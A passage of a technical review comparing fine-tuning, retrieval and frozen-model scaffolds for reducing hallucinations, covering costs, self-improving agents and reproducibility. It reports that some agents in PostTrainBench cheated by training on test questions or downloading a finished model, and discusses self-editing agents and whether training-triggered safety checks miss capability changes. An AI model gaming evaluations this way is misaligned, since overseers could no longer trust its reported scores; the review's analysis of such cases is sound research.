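| 2024 | Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 67.2 | 32.9 | 83.2 |
| 2024 | Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6 | 75.3 | 39.2 | 88.4 |

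Retrieval clearly beats training on articles, even when the 2023 models also trained on ten rewordings of each passage. Llama 2 trained without the rewordings scored only 21.9%, far below the unchanged model. The 2023 results also suggest that training can make a model worse at using retrieved text. When both used retrieval, the models trained on rewordings scored 4.5 to 6.5 points lower than the unchanged models.

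The high scores after SFT are weaker evidence for tuning than they appear, because the comparison favoured the tuned models. They had an output layer built for choosing among the options and a large set of practice questions, while the frozen models had three worked examples in the prompt. The practice questions also came from the same passages as the test questions, although a different model had written them.

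Much of the gain may therefore come from practice with the test format. Yang and colleagues ran the same comparison on school-level science questions, where SFT raised accuracy from 34–46% to 78–87%. The training questions are unlikely to have supplied most of the facts needed for the test questions, so the models had probably become better at choosing among the options. Training a model on questions about other events and then giving it retrieval would show how much of the advantage remains. All the questions in both studies were multiple-choice, so neither study measured how often a model would invent an answer.

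*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares these approaches more evenly, using the same small Llama model for each. The average score was 28.0 with documents in the prompt, 25.6 with documents in trained parameters and 30.6 with both. On PopQA's simple questions about single facts, however, adding trained parameters to the prompt did not improve the score. It was 48.7 with or without them, and 23.3 with trained parameters alone.

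Retrieval is especially useful for obscure subjects. *MatClaw* (2026), which describes an agent for materials science, reports a test of one model on three software libraries. Accuracy without retrieval ranged from 76% to 90%, depending on how popular the library was, and retrieval raised it to 97–99% for all three. On 300 questions about one library, retrieval improved accuracy by 8.7 to 13.4 points in five models of different ages. Older models with retrieval scored 96–97%, higher than the 90% that the newest models scored without it.

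The museum's catalogue is probably obscure and changes often, so this evidence favours retrieval. Fine-tuning could still serve other purposes, such as teaching the model to use the retrieved catalogue passages well.

### Better prompts for the same weights

Some errors are not caused by missing documents. Kim and colleagues' comparison of medical and general models provides little evidence about fine-tuning, but they also tested prompts that ask a model to reason step by step before it answers. These prompts significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%.

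Doctors who reviewed the remaining errors attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge. Retrieval would probably prevent few of those errors, because a model can have every relevant document and still put a patient's symptoms in the wrong order.

Other medical results are less consistent. *Med-HEAL* (2026) reports that one form of step-by-step prompting raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 76.9% to 78.3%, but such prompts slightly lowered accuracy in some other cases. Adding retrieved worked examples gave little or no improvement, and one type of example lowered the accuracy of BioMistral, a medical model, from 53.8% to 48.4%. These figures measure accuracy, while Kim and colleagues counted hallucinations. Several of the models also scored about 89% without the added prompts or examples, which left little room for improvement.

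*Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* describes a more elaborate scaffold, Med-RISE, added to four existing models. It reduced hallucinations in their reasoning by 12 to 18 percentage points; GPT-4's rate fell from 35.3% to 22.5%. The effect on final answers was sometimes much smaller. The accuracy of ChatGLM-6B, the smallest model, rose from 23% to 25% on American medical licensing questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

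A system can also reword the question before the model answers it. In *No One Size Fits All*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) tried five kinds of rewriting with GPT-4o on 16 sets of questions, including paraphrasing, simplifying and adding detail. Average accuracy was 68.1% with the original wording and 68.2% with paraphrasing, but fell to 61.9% when the system always added detail.

Cho and colleagues then used a program that chose a rewrite for each question from 17 features of its wording, and that learned by trial which rewrites led to good answers. Average accuracy rose to 76.6%, but most of the gain probably came from something in the experiment other than fitting the rewrite to the question. A version that didn't use the question's features still scored 75.6%. Without information about the question, a program should do no better on average than the best single rewrite, and no single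 rewrite averaged above 68.2%. The program also learned by comparing answers with the correct ones, which a working system seldom has.

### Adding knowledge without adding text

Other researchers keep the original weights but change how the model receives outside knowledge. Yu and colleagues suggest that models ignore retrieved passages partly because the passage and the question compete for the same attention. If S_K is the total attention score of the passage's tokens and S_X that of the other tokens, the passage's share of the attention is

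S_K / (S_K + S_X).

If the passage's total is 2 and the question's is 8, the passage receives 20% of the attention. TokenMem reads the passage in a separate attention step, so the question can't reduce the passage's share. A small trained component then controls how much of the result reaches the rest of the model.

TokenMem increased how often the largest model, Qwen3-14B, followed conflicting passages, from 19% to 84% on science questions and from 48% to 85% on medical ones. However, its accuracy on ordinary news questions was 88% with TokenMem, compared with 97% with plain retrieval. A Llama model followed conflicting medical passages 28% of the time with TokenMem, compared with 45% with plain retrieval.

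The improvement may come more from the training examples than from the separate attention step. Some examples required the model to follow a passage that contradicted its knowledge, and without them it almost never followed such passages. The models with plain retrieval had no comparable training. TokenMem also adds 3 to 7 million trained parameters, so it is not strictly a frozen model in the sense used here. Those parameters act only when there is a passage to read, so answers without one should stay the same.

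*Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a frozen model private knowledge as a fixed number of vectors instead of text. This makes the system less dependent on finding the right passage. But people can't read the vectors, so it is harder to check an answer against its source.

### When fine-tuning is the better choice

Fine-tuning works well when the answer must be one of a few fixed labels. After LoRA training, the disaster system identified the type of event with about 98.8% accuracy and sorted messages by humanitarian category, a harder task, with 79.6% accuracy. On the harder task, retrieval raised the untuned model's accuracy by up to 13.1 points but lowered the tuned model's by 0.3 to 2.1 points in every configuration, apparently because the tuned model had already learned what the retrieved examples could have shown it.

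Specialist training can also reduce errors in a small model's longer answers. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, doctors judged 18.5% of responses from Gemma 3 inaccurate and 15.4% of those from MedGemma, its medical version. The difference is small, and doctors' ratings can vary.

Tuning can also save money. If each request includes 2,000 tokens of instructions and examples, and a tuned model needs only 200, tuning saves 180 million tokens over 100,000 requests. That may justify the cost of training for a simple task that runs all day, but not for one that changes every month.

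*Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026) makes a broader case for tuning. A tuned model with 8 billion weights scored 2.92 on questions about technical standards for rivers and sediment control. A general model with 20 billion weights scored 2.29 alone and 2.62 with retrieval from a network of linked facts, and ran at less than half the speed in both cases. The paper concludes that specialisation matters more than size. But the two models had different base models, and the 8-billion-weight model was not tested without tuning, so some of its advantage may have existed before the training.

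Fine-tuning and retrieval can also do different jobs in the same system. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights that its builders tuned to read retrieved regulations on their own hardware. The training examples mix the relevant passage with unhelpful ones, but some leave it out so that the model learns not to invent an answer. Training teaches the model how to use the regulations, which stay in documents that staff can update.

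Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tuned both the embedding model and the answering model. Training them separately, together or in two phases improved the answers by about the same amount, but the computation required differed considerably. A builder can therefore choose the least compute-intensive method that suits the available data.

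### Why builders leave the weights alone

Most of builders' reasons for not tuning a model are practical. Cho and colleagues at JPMorgan designed their method for closed models because most institutions use these models and can't change their weights. Yu and colleagues wanted to add, correct or remove facts without retraining.

A lack of suitable data is another obstacle, particularly in medicine. Kim and colleagues point out that preference training needs many high-quality judgements from experts, who are scarce and expensive, and that privacy rules limit the use of patient records.

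Limited GPU memory is a weaker reason to use a frozen model than it used to be. The builders of the financial compliance system note that full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model needs more GPU memory than many compliance teams are likely to have. Instead of using a frozen model, they turned to QLoRA, which stores the original weights in a compressed form and trains a small adapter on a single GPU.

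Upgrading to a new model is also easier when a system leaves the weights unchanged. The retrieval system in *MatClaw* helped all five models it was tested with. Fine-tuning, however, has to be repeated on a new model when the base model is withdrawn. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a Google customer described running a service on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google planned to shut that model down in June 2026, but in April the customer could not yet tune any of its successors.

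None of these reasons is that fine-tuning might add hallucinations. That concern comes mainly from researchers who study tuning. Porwal and colleagues, for example, warn against relying on fine-tuning alone to prevent hallucinations in specialist models. The concern may also influence system builders who don't mention it, but their papers give better evidence for the practical reasons.

Fine-tuning is also becoming harder to access. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and customers who still use it can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027. On January 14, the company will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and all tuned versions of them. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the company's forum, one developer complained that supervised fine-tuning had already been limited to versions of GPT-4.1. Microsoft, which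 also hosts OpenAI's models, has kept training open for longer, but *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026) limits this to current customers and those two older models.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning, though mostly of smaller or older models:

- **Anthropic.** AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* advertises tuning as a way for the model to acquire specialised business knowledge, which is the use that the experiments with unknown facts give most reason to doubt.
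- **Amazon.** The same list includes several of the company's own Nova models, among them Nova 2 Lite.
- **Google.** According to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), customers could tune Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 models in June 2026. The only Pro model on that list was the older 2.5 Pro.

A company that wants to use one of the most capable closed models will therefore usually have to use it frozen, whatever its views on hallucination. Anyone who wants to tune a model can download an open one, such as Qwen or Llama, but it may be less capable.

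## What frozen models make easier or harder to automate

Adapting a system to a new task takes work whether or not the weights change. The table compares the two pipelines and lists the decisions that usually still need a person.

| Stage | Fine-tuning | Frozen model | Decisions for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the task | Write test questions and correct answers | The same | What counts as correct, and when to abstain |
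| Preparing material | Collect training examples and check their facts | Write prompts, connect documents and tools | Which sources to trust |
| Adapting | Run training with several settings | Revise prompts and code | Few, once good tests exist |
| Choosing a version | Compare checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Compare prompts and scaffolds | How many refusals to accept for fewer errors |
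| Checking for damage | Test old knowledge after every run | Test the whole system after every change | Whether the tests still resemble real use |
| Changing the model | Train and test again | Test again and repair prompts | Which failures matter |

The main extra burden of tuning is checking for lost knowledge. This check has to compare individual answers because average scores can hide losses, as *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) confirmed in experiments with small Qwen models. A frozen model doesn't need this check, but changing its prompts also has side effects. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that a series of small fixes can gradually worsen other behaviour, and recommends running every test before each change.

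Agents can now do much of the tuning. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to improve a base model's score on a chosen test. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of function calling, compared with 67% for the official chat version, although the official version also has to be good at many other things. The system described in *TrainExplorer* (2026), which plans its training strategy from research papers, scored 39.02 on the whole benchmark, compared with 36.23 for OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol.

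Some agents in *PostTrainBench* cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model, so a person still has to check how an agent got its score. Agents may also need help with the overall plan. *RSI-Prime* (2026) cites research in which agents fixed their code and reran training but rarely changed their initial strategy in response to the results.

### Repairing prompts when the model changes

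A builder can often put a stronger model into a frozen system by changing one line of code, but the old prompts may not suit it. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe this problem at their company, Tursio, whose product turns plain-English questions into database queries. Their prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, the model they had built the product on, but only 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. Some failures were hallucinations, such as names of database columns that did not exist.

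The team rewrote the prompts with more explicit rules, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. The method repeats repairs until nothing fails, which partly guarantees a perfect score, so the result doesn't show how well the new prompts handle unfamiliar questions. To prepare for later changes, the team assembled 110 test questions based on customers' use of the product. A program can run these and identify the prompts that fail, but people still have to check that the questions make sense.

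How much repair a system needs after a model change depends on the prompt as well as the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared two prompts for judging search results. When a newer model replaced an older one, the system lost much more of its earlier abilities with one prompt than with the other in nearly all the model families tested. Many systems also have several prompts to check. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a typical business application that uses separate prompts to screen, classify, reword and answer a question, and to format the answer.

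Programs can easily detect some of these failures. In a small test of several Claude models with the same prompts, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one model wrote JavaScript when it should have written Python. An incorrect donor name in the museum's system would be harder to catch, because a program needs a correct answer to compare it with.

### Paying once or paying for every query

The savings from shorter prompts repay the cost of tuning only after enough queries. If tuning costs F_T and preparing the frozen system costs F_P, and each query then costs c_T or c_P, tuning pays for itself after

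N = (F_T − F_P) / (c_P − c_T)

queries. The figures below are illustrative, except that the frozen system's token counts are Tursio's averages, spread over about 33 model calls per query. The assumed prices are $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens.

| | Frozen model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial work, including staff time | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Input tokens per query | 6,000 | 1,500 |
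| Output tokens per query | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost per query | $0.020 | $0.011 |

Tuning costs $9,000 more at first and saves $0.009 per query, so it breaks even after a million queries. At 10,000 queries a day, that takes 100 days. At 2,000 a day, it takes 500 days, and if the developer withdraws the base model before then, as may happen, the builder would have to pay for training again.

Differences in accuracy can outweigh these savings. If correcting each wrong answer takes a dollar of staff time, one extra error per hundred queries costs $0.01 per query, more than tuning saves on tokens. A builder should therefore measure both systems' error rates before comparing their token costs.

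### Improving the scaffold automatically

Once a system has a reliable test, a program can also improve its prompts and code. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time t as

A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), with Σ_t = (p_t, m_t, T_t, g_t),

where θ is the model's weights and Σ the scaffold, which consists of prompts p, memory m, tools T and control code g. When only the scaffold changes, an update is

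Σ_{t+1} = U_Σ(Σ_{1:t}, E(π_{θ_t,Σ_t}; Σ_t, C_t)), θ_{t+1} = θ_t.

Here π is the agent's behaviour with its current weights and scaffold, and C_t is the set of tasks it works on. E stands for running the agent on those tasks, which produces scores, records of failures and proposed changes. U_Σ is the rule for choosing which changes to keep, given the earlier scaffolds. The simplest rule is to keep a change if it raises the score.

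For the museum, a program might detect that searches fail when the system drops the word "brass" from a question. It could add an instruction to keep descriptive words, rerun the tests and keep the instruction if more answers are right. Ren and colleagues note that such changes are usually faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to the weights.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to an agent that writes software. The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each round, the system chose an earlier agent, favouring those that scored well and had few successors. Another model, OpenAI's o1, read records of the agent's failures and proposed an improvement. The agent then edited its own code, and the system tested the result. The system kept every new agent that could still edit code, even if it scored lower, because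 a later change might build on it.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of tasks the system solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The changes included editing parts of a file instead of overwriting it, and making several attempts and choosing the best. The system reached only 39.7% when it always built on the highest-scoring agent, and 23.0% when it kept only the latest working agent. Keeping a change only if it helps immediately is simple to automate, but it can miss better combinations of changes.

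Choosing the best of many agents exaggerates the improvement, because some high scores are partly luck. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the best agent scored 38.0% on the tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full set. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the full set was probably not much harder. Even on the full set, the score more than doubled, and the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot.

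The improved scaffold sometimes worked even better with a newer model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the improved one. Switching to the newer model without improving the scaffold would have gained nothing. But the scaffold developed for Polyglot, with o3-mini answering the tasks, raised the two Claude models' scores by only about one point each.

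The search on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, so using a frozen model can be expensive at first too. People also had to choose the tests and design the search procedure, which the agents could not change.

These benchmarks count solved tasks and don't measure hallucinations. If the test gives no credit for abstaining, an automatic search for a question-answering scaffold could increase false answers, because it would keep scaffolds that guess. To prevent this, the builder has to make the test subtract points for wrong answers before starting the search.

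### Changing both the scaffold and the weights

SIA, the system that sorted Chinese criminal cases, can update both parts. After each run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 uses the results to choose whether to rewrite the scaffold or train a LoRA adapter for a second model, gpt-oss-120b. Hebbar and colleagues also tested SIA on speeding up a calculation used in predicting protein structures and on removing noise from measurements of gene activity. Higher scores are better in every row.

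| Task | First version | Best with scaffold changes only | Best with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Faster calculation (speed score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise (quality score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Scaffold changes produced most of the improvement on the first and third tasks. Weight updates produced nearly all of it on the second, where better code for the graphics processor cut the running time from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds. But the system always started by changing the scaffold and updated the weights only when progress stalled. The study reports no results for weight updates alone, which might have achieved some of the same early gains.

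In the legal task, the scaffold changes included building and adjusting a conventional text classifier, which let the system learn from labelled cases while the language model's weights stayed fixed. The training stage then rewarded the model for scripts that did well on the test cases themselves, so accuracy on new cases may be lower than 70.1%.

Hebbar and colleagues argue that weight updates provide knowledge that no prompt or scaffold can. The noise-removal task is a weak example, because a person could have added the change to the scaffold without training the model. After training, the model added two lines of code that replaced negative values with zero and rounded the results to whole numbers, since gene counts can't be negative or fractional. The automatic search had failed to find that change.

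Hebbar and colleagues also warn that both kinds of update are optimized for the same score. Each part can become tuned to weaknesses in the test and in the current version of the other part, so the combined system may do worse when either changes. Automating both parts makes the quality of the test even more important.

### The ceiling of a frozen model

If the weights never change, improvements to the scaffold may eventually run out. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, make this argument for agents that repeatedly revise their own code. Let V(z) be the quality of a draft z, and V*(θ) the highest quality that a model with weights θ can reach with any scaffold it can build. If round t improves the draft by η_t on average, then

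η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ V*(θ) − V(z₀),

where z₀ is the first draft. If the first draft scores 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, all later improvements together can't exceed 0.3, so the system can improve by 0.05 at most six times.

The calculation is simple because the argument assumes the ceiling exists. It also assumes that a better scaffold can let the same model reach new solutions. A system with a frozen model could therefore keep improving for a long time, and we can't tell from the ceiling how soon progress will slow. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that safety checks triggered only by new training could miss important changes in what a system can do.

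The ceiling may also be far above what the model can do alone. Olmo's much higher factual accuracy with search tools suggests this. And the formula covers only scaffolds the model can build itself, but a person or a stronger model may build a better one. In SIA, Claude wrote the scaffold for gpt-oss-120b.

In the main experiment, two Claude models had four rounds each to fix 55 software problems. For the stronger model, Sonnet, the average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 over the three rounds of revision. For the weaker one, Haiku, it fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033. These shrinking gains are consistent with a ceiling but don't establish one, because the agents stopped working on a problem once they had solved it. Solved problems counted as zero gain in the later averages, and the remaining ones were probably harder.

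Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 real programming sessions in which people worked with AI. People tended to change less code as a session went on, but 9,395 sessions from before AI tools showed a similar decline. People normally make large changes first and small corrections later, so this pattern can't show that the model had reached a limit.

In the strongest result, Sonnet solved 85–89% of the 55 problems and Haiku solved 44–49%, counting a problem as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. Combining more copies of similar models may help much less than choosing a better model. On 23 of the 55 problems, most of the 30 sets of runs with the two models failed, so a majority vote would have failed too. A system that checks facts by asking the same model repeatedly could have the same weakness.

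To test the ceiling directly, researchers would keep the model fixed, add tools one at a time, and measure which new problems it could solve given many attempts. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed this experiment but did not run it. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved greatly with fixed weights, but its scores don't distinguish newly solvable problems from ones the model could already solve occasionally.

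### Repeated updates to the weights

Training can raise the best performance a model can reach, but a model that keeps training may forget what it learned before. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues studied this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) with SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model writes statements that follow from it, and a program trains the model on them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for writing material that helps it answer questions without seeing the passage.

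For single passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training, 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 47.0% with SEAL. The researchers then gave the model a series of passages, updating its weights after each one and retesting it on the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined over eight updates but did not collapse.

This is evidence that new updates make the model forget facts it learned from earlier ones. It doesn't show how much knowledge from pre-training was lost, and SEAL had no mechanism to limit forgetting. *STABLE* (2025) adds one by testing each proposed update for forgetting before accepting it. Testing takes time, however, and SEAL already needs 30 to 45 seconds to train and evaluate the model on one set of material. Its reinforcement learning repeats this hundreds of times. Someone also has to supply SEAL with questions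 and answers for every passage.

Automatic updates to the weights can succeed when the system rejects most of them. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights between sessions of simulated household tasks. It compared each edited version with the previous one and kept only one edit in four sessions. That edit raised the share of tasks completed from 41.6% to 45.2%, remained useful afterwards and required no extra computation per step.

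But one successful edit is weak evidence about the effect of dozens, and household tasks are a poor test of whether a model has lost facts. Comparing each version only with the previous one can also miss slow damage. If every update lost 1% of the remaining facts, each loss might be too small for the test to detect, but only about 60% of the facts would remain after 50 updates. A system that keeps updating its weights should therefore also compare each new version with the original model.

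## Whether results from frozen and fine-tuned models can be reproduced

Researchers can compare an updated model with its original only while the original still exists. A team that has downloaded a model can keep a copy, but a team that uses a model through another company's interface can't, even if it never tunes the model. Repeating a result later therefore depends more on who holds the weights than on whether anyone tuned them.

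### Same output, same conclusion, same system

Suppose the museum tests a frozen system and a tuned one on the same 100 questions, and the frozen one gives fewer wrong answers. Someone repeating the test might want both systems to give exactly the same answers again, or, less strictly, might want to find again that the frozen system makes fewer errors, even if the wording and exact counts differ. Another team might want to rebuild both systems from the museum's published description and see whether they perform about as well as the originals.

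The Association for Computing Machinery defines reproducing a result as obtaining it again with the original authors' materials, and replicating it as obtaining it again with independently developed ones. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) cites both definitions but uses the terms interchangeably, because neither definition fits well when a hosted model may have changed since the original study.

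Google never released the weights of the PaLM 2 model that Gekhman and colleagues used, so nobody outside the original team can regenerate their outputs. A conclusion can still hold up in other models, and Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern in three open ones.

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency is weak evidence that an answer is true. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) asked models each question about materials ten times. When the answer was a number, untuned models often gave nearly the same wrong number in every run. Fine-tuning generally improved accuracy. It also reduced the variety among the ten answers by 25–99% when the answer was a word or a category, but for numerical answers the variety fell in some models and rose in others.

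### Who holds the weights

| | Weights left as released | Weights tuned further |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable model | Anyone who keeps a copy can rerun it | Anyone can rerun it if the builder publishes the tuned weights, or the adapter and the exact base model |
| Hosted model | Outsiders can rerun it only while the company offers it, and it may change before then | The same limits apply, and the tuned version disappears with its base model |

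In the materials study, Venugopal and colleagues tested both downloadable models, such as Llama 3, and OpenAI's hosted models, with and without fine-tuning. They published LoRA adapters for the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral families, which other teams can load without repeating the training. They could not publish the weights of the OpenAI models because they had no access to them.

A fine-tuned model can be easier to rerun than a frozen one. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, although some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access after that. Everyone else will be unable to rerun an experiment on GPT-5, even if they have every prompt. The fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, a much older model, will still work.

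Companies can also preserve a retired model, but outside researchers benefit only if they get access to it. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models, but its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the drawbacks of retiring models.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness of sampling because the program then always picks the most probable token. Another option is to fix the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the sampling, not small numerical differences in the probabilities.

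These differences arise because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down each time, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. In a language model, a rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first.

Answers vary partly because of batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The number of requests affects how the software divides up the sums, and users can't see or control how busy the server is. Rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, because the same calculation on the same machine normally adds the numbers in the same order.

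Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 distinct responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference would not affect a count of hallucinations.

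The researchers then used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often batching changes a model's most probable next token. They ran a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights on each text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared 32,640 predictions. The most probable token changed 320 times in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and 45 times in float16, a more precise 16-bit format. It never changed in a 32-bit format, which needs about twice the memory and computation.

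Even rare changes add up over a long answer. If each token has a 0.2% chance of changing, independently of the others, then 45% of 300-token answers will contain at least one changed token (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰).

In a related float16 test, every change occurred where the two leading tokens had almost the same score. A model's answers are therefore probably most likely to vary between runs on facts it only half knows, because a right and a wrong answer may have nearly equal scores.

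Fine-tuning can reduce this variation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to widen the gap between its two most likely next tokens, which reduced the share of differing answers to school mathematics problems from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The training favours whichever token the model already ranks highest, so it could also make a wrong answer more repeatable.

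A quick check can miss the effect of batch size on results. One model's results did not depend on batch size with texts of 512 tokens, but they did for some batch sizes with texts of 384 tokens. Results can also change on another computer. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites research in which the type and number of graphics processors changed the outputs and accuracy of reasoning models at temperature zero. Owning the weights makes it possible to rerun a model, but identical outputs also require the same software, hardware and number format, and either the same batches or software whose results do not depend on them.

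### Hosted models that change

A program can request a model from OpenAI by an undated name, such as "gpt-4o", which may later refer to a newer model, or by a dated name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". Using the dated name is called version pinning. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) warns that the weights, prompts and safety filters behind an undated name can all change without notice.

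A provider may put hidden instructions before the user's prompt. Like retrieved documents, these can change the answer even if the weights stay the same.

An automatic check of 200 open-source systems found that 72 had model calls that didn't specify a fixed model version. Mahmoudi and colleagues reviewed 23 of the warnings by hand and found 22 to be correct, but they did not estimate how many cases the check had missed, so the true number may be higher.

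Venugopal and colleagues tracked four hosted GPT models for 18 months. Each time, they used the same prompts and test set to have the models predict band gaps, which affect how well a material conducts electricity. The table shows each model's average error, in electronvolts, and the largest deviation from that average at any point.

| Hosted model | Average error | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
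| Fine-tuned GPT | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

The researchers attribute GPT-4o's large deviation to a change in OpenAI's service on November 20, 2024. One GPT-4o version has that date in its name, which suggests that their requests had started going to a new model and that pinning the model version might have prevented the deviation.

The smaller deviations are harder to interpret because some variation would come from sampling, at a temperature of 0.1, and some from batching. Testing a downloaded model on the same dates would have shown how much variation to expect without any update. The tuned model's deviation was between those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so there is no sign that tuning made a hosted model more or less stable over time.

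### Models that disappear

Pinning doesn't help once the company withdraws the dated version. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised ones, but may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It gave GPT-5's users six months' notice and announced GPT-4o's shutdown on October 14, 2026, three months in advance. Anthropic also regularly retires older models, according to *Model deprecations*.

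Scientific publishing is slow compared with the pace at which models are retired. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to find model names in the abstracts of biomedical papers published between January 2022 and March 2026. The 50 most common models accounted for 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of these mentions, the model's retirement date fell before the paper's publication or less than two years after it. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a third were published after its retirement.

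The overall share is now probably higher. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their figures, but OpenAI has since set one for January 14, 2027. Counting every mention of these two models would raise the share to about 58%, although some of the papers may be too old to qualify. The dated GPT-4o version they used for their own analysis is also on OpenAI's retirement list, but they accessed it through Microsoft, which may keep it available longer.

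These figures count the studies that nobody will be able to rerun. A finding about GPT-4o may still be true of that model, or of language models in general, after the model is no longer available.

Hosting services can also withdraw open models. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested open models through one commercial service between May 30 and June 11, 2026. By August 17, the service had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of the eight in its main ranking.

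Sarkar concludes that the study as specified can no longer be run. But Google publishes the weights of Gemma 3, one of the withdrawn models, so another researcher could download it and repeat that part of the test. The results might differ slightly, because the service may have used different software or a less precise number format. Researchers could not repeat the test even approximately with a withdrawn closed model, because its weights are not published.

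### Repeating the fine-tuning

Rerunning a tuned model requires only its weights, while rebuilding it requires the base model, training data, code and settings. Even then, a second training run will usually produce somewhat different weights.

Fine-tuning results vary between runs partly because of the random seed, which affects both the order of the training examples and the starting values of parameters, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) repeated fine-tuning with five seeds on a range of language tasks. On the most variable task, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.2). If a tuned model beats a frozen one by three points after a single training run, the lead may therefore come from a favorable seed. No seed was consistently better than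 the others, so the remedy is to train several times and report the spread.

The order of the training data can affect the final loss as much as the starting values of the weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of a model with 300 million weights for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting values varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. These were pre-training runs, so the effect may be larger or smaller in fine-tuning.

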